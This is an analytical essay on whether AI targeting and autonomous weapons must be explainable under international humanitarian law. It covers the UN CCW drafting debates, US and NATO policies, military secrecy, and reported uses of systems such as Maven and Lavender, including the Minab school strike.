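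A commander using the weapon needs to foresee how it will behave in the place where she wants to use it, given the number of people there and the tricks the enemy is likely to try. She does not need to follow the algorithm, and it would be unrealistic to expect her to analyse it when lives are at stake. She can predict the weapon's behaviour from the test findings if somebody passes them on. After the Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, investigators found that its designers had paid too little attention to finding its weaknesses, so the crews didn't know about them. This is compatible with automation bias, since crews who have heard of no weaknesses have little reason to doubt the machine.

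After a wrongful attack, the state has to find the cause and prevent it from recurring in any weapon that uses the same software. This is hard if the model is opaque, and harder if the weapon destroyed itself on impact. Opacity also makes it difficult to hold anyone criminally responsible for harm that nobody could foresee.

Kwik and Van Engers conclude that these duties become difficult or impossible to fulfil if a weapon is fully opaque, so a state arguably cannot use it lawfully. They accept that making a weapon understandable has drawbacks, since developers might have to freeze its model after training or remove the randomness that keeps an enemy from predicting it.

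Kwik and Van Engers's conclusion might not rule out many weapons. They distinguish a completely opaque system from a weaker kind of black box, whose variables people can at least loosely rank by importance. Attribution methods such as SHAP produce a ranking for almost any network, though often an unreliable one. Kwik and Van Engers also report the suggestion that commanders would probably need to understand only how inputs affect outputs. Testers can study this without looking inside the network. On this reading, what they require before and during use is close to thorough testing. Their position differs most from Boothby's question after an accident, when investigators can get a failure rate from the test record but not a cause.

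Kwik and Van Engers later addressed the choice between a more accurate model and a more explainable one in *Performance or Explainability?* (2023). A simpler model is easier to understand but typically predicts less well, and a less reliable weapon makes more errors (Asser Institute, 2024). Kwik and Van Engers derive a guideline from existing rules, such as the ban on indiscriminate weapons and the duty to minimise the risk to civilians. Under this guideline, a state should put performance first among models that meet IHL's minimums for both performance and explainability.

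For example, suppose a state requires a detector to be right at least 95% of the time and to score at least 3 out of 5 for explainability:

| Model | Accuracy | Explainability | Result under the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 1 | Rejected, because nobody can explain it well enough |
| B | 97% | 3 | Chosen |
| C | 96% | 5 | Acceptable, but less accurate than B |
| D | 90% | 5 | Rejected, because it makes too many errors |

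Someone who cared only about results would choose model A and accept that nobody could find out why it failed in the remaining 1% of cases. Under the guideline, the state gives up two percentage points of accuracy to avoid this, but not another for the fuller explanations of model C. If no model reached both minimums, the state would have to do without the weapon.

This is a reasonable compromise, but the guideline is qualitative, so a state has to supply the numbers itself. Explainability lacks the natural scale that accuracy has, and two experts might give the same detector a 2 and a 4, depending on whom they expect to use the explanation. A state that badly wants model A could also lower the second minimum. The minimum should probably also depend on the task, since a gun that defends a ship against missiles needs less explanation than a program that selects people as targets.

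### What governments have asked for

The most detailed public policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires that "relevant personnel" be able to inspect, audit and explain a weapon's technology and data, to a degree that fits the potential consequences of a mistaken attack. The directive does not define "relevant personnel" or require anyone to explain individual outputs, so an engineer who could describe the training data and the design might satisfy the requirement. The directive also requires that operators get an interface that trained people can readily understand.

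The directive is much more specific about tests and reviews. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after changes. Lawyers review it before formal development and again before the forces field it. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons at both points, and again if the algorithms or intended targets change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The directive aims to reduce failures to "acceptable levels", and makes clear that this does not mean the lowest possible risk.

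The requirement for senior approval has large exceptions. It does not apply to supervised systems that defend bases or ships against incoming objects, or to weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. A program that only proposes targets therefore does not trigger it. The deputy secretary can also waive it when there is an urgent military need. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to go through this review.

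NATO's first AI strategy, published in 2021, included a principle of explainability and traceability, which called for military AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The revised strategy of 2024 recommitted the alliance to its principles and acknowledged that models had become more complex, but according to Sullivan it set no goals for making them explainable. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares NATO's requirement for "clear human responsibility" with the requirement for "appropriate human oversight" in Britain's 2024 policy. Neither phrase makes clear whether the responsible human must understand why the software proposed a target.

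The Political Declaration of 2023 omits the American directive's requirement that relevant personnel be able to explain the technology. It does call for auditable methods and documentation, closely following the US military's principle of traceability, which the directive also contains. A state could therefore satisfy the declaration by keeping excellent records of how it built a detector, even if it could not explain why the detector marked a particular house.

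| Policy | What it asks for | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| NATO strategy, 2021 | "Appropriately understandable and transparent" systems | A principle |
| US directive, January 2023 | Technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can explain | Required, but not for each output |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation | Not mentioned |
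| NATO revised strategy, 2024 | Renewed commitment to the 2021 principles | No new goals |
| US presidential memorandum, June 2026 | Reliable, robust, steerable and controllable systems | Not mentioned |

Sullivan blames this retreat partly on the success of ChatGPT and similar systems, which encouraged developers to build first and explain later, and partly on the belief that better models are harder to explain.

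The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the US directive and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending.

A new version has to be consistent with the memorandum, which leaves out explainability but does not forbid the Pentagon from keeping the existing requirement. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon has also moved to make its suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. If a supplier agrees, its contract would no longer rule out a use that military lawyers consider lawful, so the lawyers' view of what IHL requires a commander to understand would matter even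 more.

The memorandum relies heavily on testing and orders standard test methods within 120 days. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, which people can do to some extent without knowing why the system acts as it does. Its definition of robustness is more ambitious, because a system must keep performing under varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The Pentagon cannot establish that a system meets this definition through trials inside the intended conditions, however many it runs.

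## The explainability clause in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

A national policy on explainable weapons binds only the state that adopts it. In Geneva, states spent more than two years on a clause that would have asked all of them to ensure that autonomous weapons are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary weapons through separate protocols. In 2023 its member states asked their expert group, the GGE, to formulate, by consensus, the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons. They left open whether it would be a binding protocol or something weaker. The group met for 30 days over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, describes the process in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic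 transcript. The group mostly argued over a "rolling text", a draft that the chair kept revising.

### Two years of drafts

Under the draft of 26 July 2024, the effects of these weapons "must be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to allow lawful use. For this purpose, states would have had to limit the types of target, the number of attacks, and the duration, area and scale of an operation. They would also have had to train operators and prevent a weapon from changing its own mission without human control. *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), by the campaign group Article 36, reproduces the draft.

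These limits would make a weapon more predictable, because a munition that may attack only tanks, in one valley, for one hour has fewer ways to behave unexpectedly. But they would not help anyone explain why it had mistakenly attacked a tractor.

A later version called for effects that are explainable "to those responsible for their use", according to Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). This was an improvement because it specified who should receive the explanation.

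The CCW GGE on LAWS version of 18 December 2025 omitted all four words. States were instead to ensure that those responsible for using a weapon could adequately anticipate and control its effects. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the chair described the changes to this part of the text partly as streamlining to avoid duplication. Some participants wanted the missing language back, as did Human Rights Watch, which considered the four characteristics essential to meaningful human control.

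In March 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots suggested in *Box IV* (2026) that, if the words could not return to their old place, they could go in the paragraph on understanding a weapon's capabilities and limits. They reappeared there, as paragraph 39(c), in the draft report that the chair circulated on 7 July, according to the UN disarmament office's list of documents (UNODA, 2026). In August the chair suggested further changes that renumbered the paragraph 40(c), the number delegates used when they debated it on 2 September.

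| Version | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| 26 July 2024 | Effects that are adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable |
| Later version quoted by Human Rights Watch | The same, with "to those responsible for their use" added |
| 18 December 2025 | Effects that users can adequately anticipate and control; none of the four words |
| 7 July 2026 | Adequately predictable and reliable targeting functions; traceability and explainability return |
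| Chair's suggestions, August 2026 | Predictable and reliable targeting functions; functioning and effects that are predictable, explainable and traceable |
| 3 September 2026 | "Explainable" removed; the other three words stay |
| Report adopted on 4 September 2026 | Apparently none of the four words; people must be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects |

The clause became less binding but broader over these drafts. In 2024 the sentence used "must", but by 2026 the whole paragraph used "should", which made the clause a recommendation. The 2024 version applied the four words only to a weapon's effects, whereas the August version also applied them to its functioning. Explaining an effect can be as simple as saying that a car burned because a warhead hit it, but explaining the functioning has to cover why the weapon selected that car.

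The adopted report kept the ban on using autonomous weapons if users cannot anticipate and limit the weapons' effects in an attack, as IHL requires. Israel had wanted to delete "anticipated". It argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to estimate civilian harm beforehand, and that unexpected things often happen in battle. The United States thought the paragraph was unclear and duplicated another one. Austria replied that the ban fully reflected existing law and had long been in the text unchallenged.

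The ban keeps much of what the word "predictable" would have added, but it does not replace "explainable", because an army can foresee a weapon's failures without knowing their cause.

The adopted report also contains a related but weaker provision. Under the December 2025 text, states were to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities, limits and anticipated effects. On 2 September the United States proposed the words "can be understood", and the chair used the same phrase in his revision the next day. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that nobody can guarantee that people will actually understand something. That is true, but a state could meet the new wording by providing an excellent manual, even if no operator had read it.

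### The arguments on 2 September

The debate survives in machine-made transcripts, beginning with the morning session in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), so the substance of what delegates said is more certain than their exact words. The chair asked them to look for compromises on the concepts and not to get stuck on whether to delete the clause. Their requests differed widely:

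| Participants | What they asked for |
|---|---|
| Pakistan, Brazil, Ireland, Norway, Austria and others | Keep all four concepts |
| France, Australia, Japan, Singapore | Add "adequately" or "sufficiently" |
| Türkiye | Restore "adequately" or a similar qualifier before "predictable and reliable" |
| United Kingdom | Add "sufficiently" before "predictable"; prefer "explainable" to "traceable" |
| India, Israel | Accept "predictable" and "reliable" with a qualifier, but not "explainable" or "traceable" |
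| China | Delete "predictable, explainable and traceable" |
| United States | Replace the clause with testing for reliability, linked to the law on attacks |
| Russia | Do not mention the concepts without first clarifying them |

Pakistan made the most complete case for the clause. Another paragraph of the draft required humans to judge, from a weapon's anticipated effects, whether its use would be lawful. Pakistan reasoned from there:

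1. People can make that judgement only if they can anticipate how the weapon will behave, so it must be predictable.
2. The judgement is worth something only if the weapon consistently behaves that way, so it must be reliable.
3. Other paragraphs required states to hold individuals accountable and investigate possible violations.
4. Investigators cannot do this afterwards unless they can reconstruct and explain what happened, so the weapon must be traceable and explainable.

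The first two steps are convincing, and Brazil derived the same two concepts from the duty to anticipate and limit the effects of an attack. The last step is convincing for traceability, but it overstates the need for explainability. Investigators with good records could establish that a commander sent a weapon into a town against its instructions, even if nobody could explain why it struck a particular house. They would need that explanation to decide whether the design was at fault and whether other weapons with the same software had the same fault.

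Italy gave a separate reason for explainability, which is that people who understand how a system reaches an outcome can identify its biases and try to correct them. This reason applies before the weapon is used, while developers can still change it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the meeting that the four concepts help users comply with IHL by helping them anticipate and limit a weapon's effects. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had made a similar point in August, arguing that the clause and the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects together put the law against indiscriminate attacks into practice. The ICRC wanted states to keep both, ban autonomous weapons that target people, and limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

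Russia objected that it did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them. It offered to help define them, separately or in the clause itself. India added that "explainable" and "traceable" are not terms of IHL, have no common interpretation and leave designers unsure what to build. Israel was unsure what standard the two words set, and worried that a rule that effects be predictable would require more certainty than the law does.

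The United States had a more basic objection to the paragraph. It said that IHL contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon, and that any such requirement should be linked to the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Its own draft would have had states test the reliability of weapons, including the functions that select targets. Someone who thinks tested performance matters more than explanation could accept that draft almost unchanged.

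China had a different reason, which was to let states regulate according to their own circumstances and to avoid interfering in their domestic affairs.

Several states mainly wanted the word "adequately" restored to the clause. The chair had removed it because it was ambiguous, but Türkiye pointed out that without it the clause seemed to demand a guarantee that nobody can give for a learning system. France thought that total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary. According to the United Nations, Australia said that a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. Norway did not think that a reader in good faith would take the clause to require certainty, but was willing to consider a qualifier.

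The United Kingdom said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are widely used technical terms with no distinct legal meaning. It took "traceable" to mean that people can reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an output, which made the term close in meaning to "explainable". It preferred to refer only to explainability and wanted a weapon's performance and outputs to be explainable to the people who decide on its development and use.

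The chair's revision the next day instead kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable". Chile regretted the change, and Stop Killer Robots saw no reason for it, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. The chair had told the meeting only that he was trying to bridge the differences by clarifying what the concepts required.

### What the clause would have required

Suppose an army sends an autonomous munition to search an area for two hours and destroy air-defence radars. It destroys a weather radar at a civilian airport instead. The August version of the clause would have been relevant at four points:

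- **Predictable:** before launch, the officer would have known which objects the munition might mistake for its targets, and could have checked whether the area contained a weather radar.
- **Reliable:** tests would have shown how consistently the munition selects the right kind of radar.
- **Traceable:** the munition would have transmitted its sensor data before it exploded, and the army would have kept them together with the software version, the target settings and the name of the person who chose them.
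- **Explainable:** engineers could have run the recording through the software again, changed one property of the radar signal at a time, and found which one had caused the mistake.

Traceability helps investigators find the responsible person, and the engineers' work also depends on the recording. Without that recording, it may be impossible to explain a particular attack, even if the software is simple.

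But the clause did not specify any of these steps. It set no error rate, no list of data to record and no period for keeping the data. The August version also no longer specified to whom a weapon had to be explainable. One state could have satisfied the clause in good faith by having engineers rerun every mistaken attack. Another could have done so by producing a ranking of the features the detector generally relies on, although such rankings can be unreliable.

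Read strictly, the August version would have excluded many weapons that rely on neural networks to recognise targets. The adverb would have prevented this, because a gun defending a ship against missiles may need less explanation than a munition flying over a town. It would also have let each state decide what explanation was adequate. By trying to remove an ambiguity, the chair therefore made the clause harder to accept for states that otherwise supported much of it.

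The adopted report relies more on tests to create understanding. In March, Stop Killer Robots had warned that realistic simulations can indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave but cannot reliably test more complex ones. The warning is too sweeping, since simulations can reveal many faults in a complex system even if they cannot rule out the rest. In August, the chair had deleted "realistic" because delegates disagreed about what it meant. The ICRC then proposed simulations that represent the expected environment as far as feasible, and several states supported this.

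### Delete or define

Russia's complaint was reasonable, because the word "traceable" alone had more than one meaning in the talks. The United Kingdom used it for reconstructing what a system had done. India opposed the word, but proposed in the same speech that states trace and keep records of weapons to stop terrorists from acquiring them. A treaty that left "traceable" undefined could have led one state to keep sensor recordings and another to keep serial numbers.

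That is a reason to define the word, and Russia itself offered to do so. The words had been in the draft since July 2024, apart from the gap that began in December 2025, so states had had time to define them. On 3 September a delegate from Nottingham University proposed a definition of each term. Traceability, for example, meant recording, keeping and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour.

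This definition is good enough to build on, but the one for explainability is weaker. It refers to understanding a weapon's inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use. An operator who knows from trials that a munition attacks anything with a certain radar signal might meet this definition and still be unable to explain a particular mistake. The definition also does not specify who has to understand the weapon. A better one would adopt the United Kingdom's idea of naming the recipients and also specify what they must be able to do, such as find the cause of a mistaken attack.

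Norway also wanted to keep the words for the time being because the group was writing elements for later work, not the instrument itself, and nobody can settle every interpretation of a concept. IHL already relies on vague terms, such as "excessive" civilian harm. But lawyers and armed forces have had decades to work out what "excessive" means, whereas "explainable" would have started with no such history.

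A definition would not have satisfied everyone who objected. It might have increased China's concern about domestic affairs, because a precise duty leaves a government less freedom than a vague one. It also would not have satisfied those who thought the text should stay close to existing IHL. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that Pakistan had answered that argument in March, saying that states should ask whether the safeguards can meet the challenges of this century, not whether the words already appear in IHL.

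The CCW's own history supports Pakistan's position. Ireland and the ICRC pointed to its amended protocol on mines, which restates general rules and then adds specific ones. In some of these, states turned a general worry about mines that stay dangerous into numerical limits that engineers can test. For anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, no more than one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days. With a back-up mechanism, no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days.

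They could do something similar for reliability. Explainability has no natural unit of measurement, so a definition would probably have to specify a task and who must be able to perform it.

Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed dropping the four terms while keeping most of their substance. They pointed out that the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects already covered predictability, the paragraphs on testing and bias covered much of reliability, and the requirement to understand a weapon covered explainability. Traceability was covered least, so they suggested adding a sentence to the paragraph on investigations saying that states should keep records, such as operational logs, that let them review how a weapon had functioned.

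This was probably the most useful proposal of the day. A ministry can require a log in a contract and check whether it exists, which it cannot do with the word "traceable". Their claim about explainability is less convincing, because an operator may understand a weapon's general limits and still not know why it attacked a particular object. The chair's next draft did not add detail to the paragraph on investigations. He said he had reduced it to its essence to avoid interfering in states' internal affairs.

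The clause's vagueness was a better reason to define it than to delete it. The deletion of "explainable" drew the most attention, but the loss of traceability may matter more in practice because the rest of the text did less to replace it.

### Consensus and the Review Conference

More than a dozen states had spoken for keeping all four concepts, while only a handful wanted to remove one or more of them. The clause would probably have survived a vote. Under consensus, however, a text can contain only what every participating state will tolerate, so a few firm objections can block wording that a large majority supports.

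The supporters also lost other parts of the text in the search for consensus. An earlier draft had included a paragraph against states manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair removed it on 3 September because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. In March the United States had rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", which many delegations considered insufficient.

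In 2024, Article 36 predicted that states would weaken the text, that they were unlikely to agree on it, and that the CCW would not produce a treaty. States did weaken the text, but they agreed on it two years later. Switzerland had described the draft of 3 September as the minimum basis for moving forward. Austria had wanted much more, but still called the agreement on core elements no minor achievement.

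The report recommended that the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the group would continue its work. States had very different hopes for that decision. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties. The ICRC wanted negotiations on a binding instrument in 2027. Austria warned that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle any of the outstanding issues.

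Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. According to the United Nations transcript of the last formal session before the report's adoption, Türkiye said that the elements created no new obligations and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. The United Kingdom and China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

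The September report left the legal form of any instrument undecided and passed the decision on a new mandate to the Review Conference. That decision also requires consensus, so states that oppose a treaty can block a mandate to negotiate one, and states that want a treaty can block a mandate limited to discussion. A mandate that leaves the legal form open is easier to agree on, but Austria's warning would apply if it led to more discussion of the same disagreements without a decision on the text's purpose.

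States that lose patience could negotiate elsewhere. Article 36 has long favoured a forum where no single country can block progress, and has pointed to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote. A treaty made that way could include a strong explainability clause, but the states most likely to build such weapons might stay out. For example, the United States, Russia and China have not joined the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which states negotiated outside the CCW.

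States could still try to bring the clause back within the CCW, since the elements do not prejudge later discussions. They would probably raise the same objections to the word "explainable". A duty to keep the sensor data, software version and settings for every attack is more likely to be accepted, because states would not first have to agree on what counts as an explanation.

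## Targeting software and military secrecy

A duty to keep records of every attack does not give anyone outside the armed forces a right to read them. After a mistaken strike, legislators, journalists and the families of the dead may not even learn which software the attackers used.

### A box inside a box

Lewis (2022), in *On 'Responsible AI' in War*, warned of a "double black box", in which military secrecy surrounds technical opacity. Deeks (2025), in *The Double Black Box*, extends the idea to national security decisions in general. In a podcast about the book, Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025) explain that the outer box is the usual secrecy around such decisions and the inner box is AI that is hard to understand.

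Suppose a program uses a man's phone records to give him a score that marks him as a fighter. An officer with clearance can see the score but not the reason for it. His family does not know that the program exists. Disclosing the score would give them a number without a reason. A better explanation method would help the officer, but nobody outside the military could check how she used it.

Lewis adds that outsiders cannot tell which measurable signs an army uses as proxies for a legal category, such as direct participation in hostilities. They therefore cannot reliably judge whether AI makes armies more or less likely to obey the law. Governments mostly respond with general assurances that they obey it.

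Civilian AI laws do not lift military secrecy. Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes military and national security uses, whether by a ministry or a private company. The legislators reasoned that each member state is responsible for its own national security and that international law is better suited to armed conflict. The exclusion depends on the use, so the Act applies if a police force adopts an army's image-recognition software. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence.

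Some of this secrecy is justified. Marijan points out that knowing how a system works could help an attacker feed it false data or interfere with it. An enemy who learned that a detector looks for aerials could take down his own aerials and put one on a block of flats. A published target file might also expose an informant. These reasons apply to details that an enemy could exploit, and are weaker for the rules on using a system or the findings about a publicly known strike. Marijan notes that some states have even disclosed the approximate number of their nuclear warheads to build confidence.

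### From a database to a missile

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

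Maven is a targeting-support system, so people still make the decision. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how the military handles a fixed site it selects in advance. The table combines that description with later press reports and the records each step would normally leave.

| Step | What happens | Likely record | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
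| Data | Intelligence staff describe a site and enter it in a database | Its classification, images, and the date of the last check | Cleared staff, though analysts' remarks may be in a separate tool |
| Model output | Maven suggests targets, ranks them and proposes weapons | Unknown to the public | Operators and others with access to the system |
| Analysts and lawyers | Lawyers examine the target list, and reviewers look again 24 to 48 hours before the strike | Their approval, or a request for a closer look | Central Command, which runs US operations in the region |
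| Approval | A senior officer adds the target to a strike list | The officer's approval and any warning on the file | Central Command and official investigators |
| Strike | A ship or aircraft fires at the coordinates | Coordinates, weapon, time, sometimes video | The military; outsiders see the damage and the fragments |
| Assessment | Analysts study the damage in up to three stages | A report for each stage | The military, intelligence agencies and, if the Pentagon agrees, Congress |

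Most of these records would make sense to a reader who doesn't know how a model works. Outsiders have little information about the model itself. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and much less often in snow. Those figures are old and cover only object recognition, which is one part of what Maven does.

### Gospel and Lavender

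Most public knowledge of Israel's targeting systems comes from anonymous officers. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published their testimony in investigations by the journalist Yuval Abraham in November 2023 and April 2024. According to these reports, the Gospel proposes buildings as targets and Lavender proposes people. Six intelligence officers spoke about Lavender, which gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants and at one point marked as many as 37,000 people.

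The army acknowledges both systems but describes them very differently. In November 2023 it wrote that the Gospel helps produce targets quickly and passes recommendations to an analyst. It responded to the reports about Lavender in April 2024.

| Question | Officers quoted by +972 and Local Call | Israeli army |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A machine-learning system that marks suspected militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, which is not a list of people to attack |
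| How do people check its output? | Some spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male | Analysts must independently verify that a target meets the legal definitions |
| How often is it wrong? | In about 10% of cases, according to a check of a sample | It denied using AI that identifies militants or predicts who is one |

If the 10% applied to the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Outsiders do not know how many people on the list the army attacked, so this figure is not an estimate of deaths.

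The two accounts of the human check could both be accurate, since the army describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. Kahn and colleagues doubt the early reports of checks lasting only seconds. Records of how long each analyst had a file open would help settle the matter, and people could read them without understanding the model. Marijan reports that Israel has denied using AI to select targets without human involvement but has provided little information about how its systems work.

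Opacity matters more for the scores. Even the army may be unable to explain why one man received a higher score than his neighbour, but it could still disclose how it chose the training data. One source told +972 that the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers among their examples. A model trained this way would probably mark more civil defence workers, and a reviewer could find the mistake by reading the list of examples.

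### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 156 civilians were killed, including 120 children, while Iranian state media put the death toll at 182. Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to operate in this war.

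The school had once been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. According to Washington Post reporting carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. The school also had a website.

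Press reports based mainly on anonymous officials describe how the mistake survived:

1. In 2019 an analyst noted that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst's tool had no connection to the database used for targeting.
2. Others reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody updated that database.
3. Before the strike, the software for preparing targets warned that the intelligence was out of date. Senior commanders went ahead anyway.
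4. Central Command created the target coordinates from old information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

Twenty-five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) made the first two points in a 13 July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the head of Central Command. CNN reported the warnings, and its sources said that commanders had ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports the last point, also from CNN.

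The speed of the campaign explains at most part of the haste. More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds, but that rate does not show how long anyone had to check a target, because many reviewers can work at once and, as the senators point out, the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

Reports on AI's role in the strike have changed. In March, according to Gizmodo, officials told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to have caused it. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists, and thought that AI might have prevented the mistake by comparing satellite images or searching the internet. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that by September, officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation were describing heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems as one of several failures.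 *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (International Business Times UK, 2026) adds that the military had reduced the staff who work to prevent civilian harm.

These accounts are compatible. People put the false entry in the database and left it there, and software may then have helped turn it into a strike faster than they could check it. The later account probably draws on more evidence, since investigators submitted their report in April, but it depends on officials whom the public cannot question. Lawfare warns against focusing on AI and cites the 2021 US strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified its targets.

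The companies' statements do not establish whether their software contributed to the strike. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest and does not directly create targets. Even if Claude suggested targets, the Minab compound was probably already on a list the military had compiled over decades.

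By 26 November, the Pentagon had still not released its findings. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a US official defended the delay to Cohen, saying the failures went back years and needed further examination. But Cohen's other sources said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with those involved, although the information could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. They also said that by early July nobody had ordered the DIA's usual full review of the intelligence. The US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace that review because the investigation was independent of the agencies involved. President Trump doubted that a conclusive report was possible.

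### What disclosure would reveal

| Missing fact | Why outsiders do not know it |
|---|---|
| Which officers overrode the warnings, and what they knew | Secrecy |
| Whether Maven or Claude suggested, ranked or summarised this site | Secrecy if the software kept a log, and poor record-keeping if it did not |
| Why a model ranked the site as it did | Opacity, if a model ranked it at all |

The most important fact is that the database described a school as a naval base, which seems to have been an ordinary error. Reporters have largely explained how it happened, despite the secrecy and without access to a model.

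An explanation of the model's output might not have helped the officers either. If a model receives a file describing a naval base and ranks the base highly, it can accurately give "naval base" as the reason. Knowing the age and source of that description would have been more useful. Commanders went ahead even though the warnings apparently gave them some of this information. More accurate software would have had the same problem unless it also checked the file against newer evidence, as Albergotti's sources suggest it could.

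Opacity would matter more if software had picked out the building from patterns in traffic or phone signals. Investigators could then have every record and still not know why the software selected a school. Secrecy keeps outsiders from learning which case occurred.

### Who can look inside

Military lawyers can review a target while there is still time to remove it from the list. Albergotti's sources said that they would have removed the site had anyone identified it as a school. But if a lawyer is wrongly told that a building is a naval base, even correct legal advice will rest on a false fact. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) adds that government lawyers will struggle to trace a model's training data, especially if a contractor trained the model.

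Inspectors general, who investigate departments from within, can read classified files and interview staff. The Pentagon's inspector general has limited independence. The defence secretary can stop an inquiry that involves sensitive operations or intelligence if necessary to protect national security, though Congress must then be told. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with those of many other departments.

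Congress has more power, because it can demand documents and withhold money. But Deeks argues that it may not know which incidents to investigate, since legislators may not learn how autonomous a system was or whether AI helped to write an intelligence report. Many in both parties also regard AI as essential to competition with China and may not want to scrutinize it closely. The Minab strike was easier to notice because it destroyed a school in public view. Even so, the senators' July letter did not get the report released, and Senator Tim Kaine, in a separate letter later that month, had to ask what procedure analysts have for reporting doubts about a target. The senators who signed the earlier letter were Democrats, then in the minority. Their party takes control of both houses in January 2027 and will then be able to issue subpoenas, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms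 and AI* (2026).

Allies can refuse to share intelligence or bases until they receive answers. But Marijan thinks it is unclear how much armed forces will tell even their allies. A government that depends on American protection may not press very hard, and it may also have its own secrets to protect.

Contractors know their models better than most officials do, but they may not know how the military uses them, as Amodei's answer shows. They also want to sell more software. Patel doubts that they will restrain their customers, and notes the book's concern that they could misrepresent how well their systems work. A company that objects takes a risk. After Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon, the government labelled it a "supply chain risk", making it the first American company to receive that label.

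Courts occasionally force disclosure. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* reports that a government legal brief revealed the use of another language model, Grok, in the Maven programme. The disclosure depended on someone bringing a lawsuit to which the fact was relevant.

### Proposals for stronger oversight

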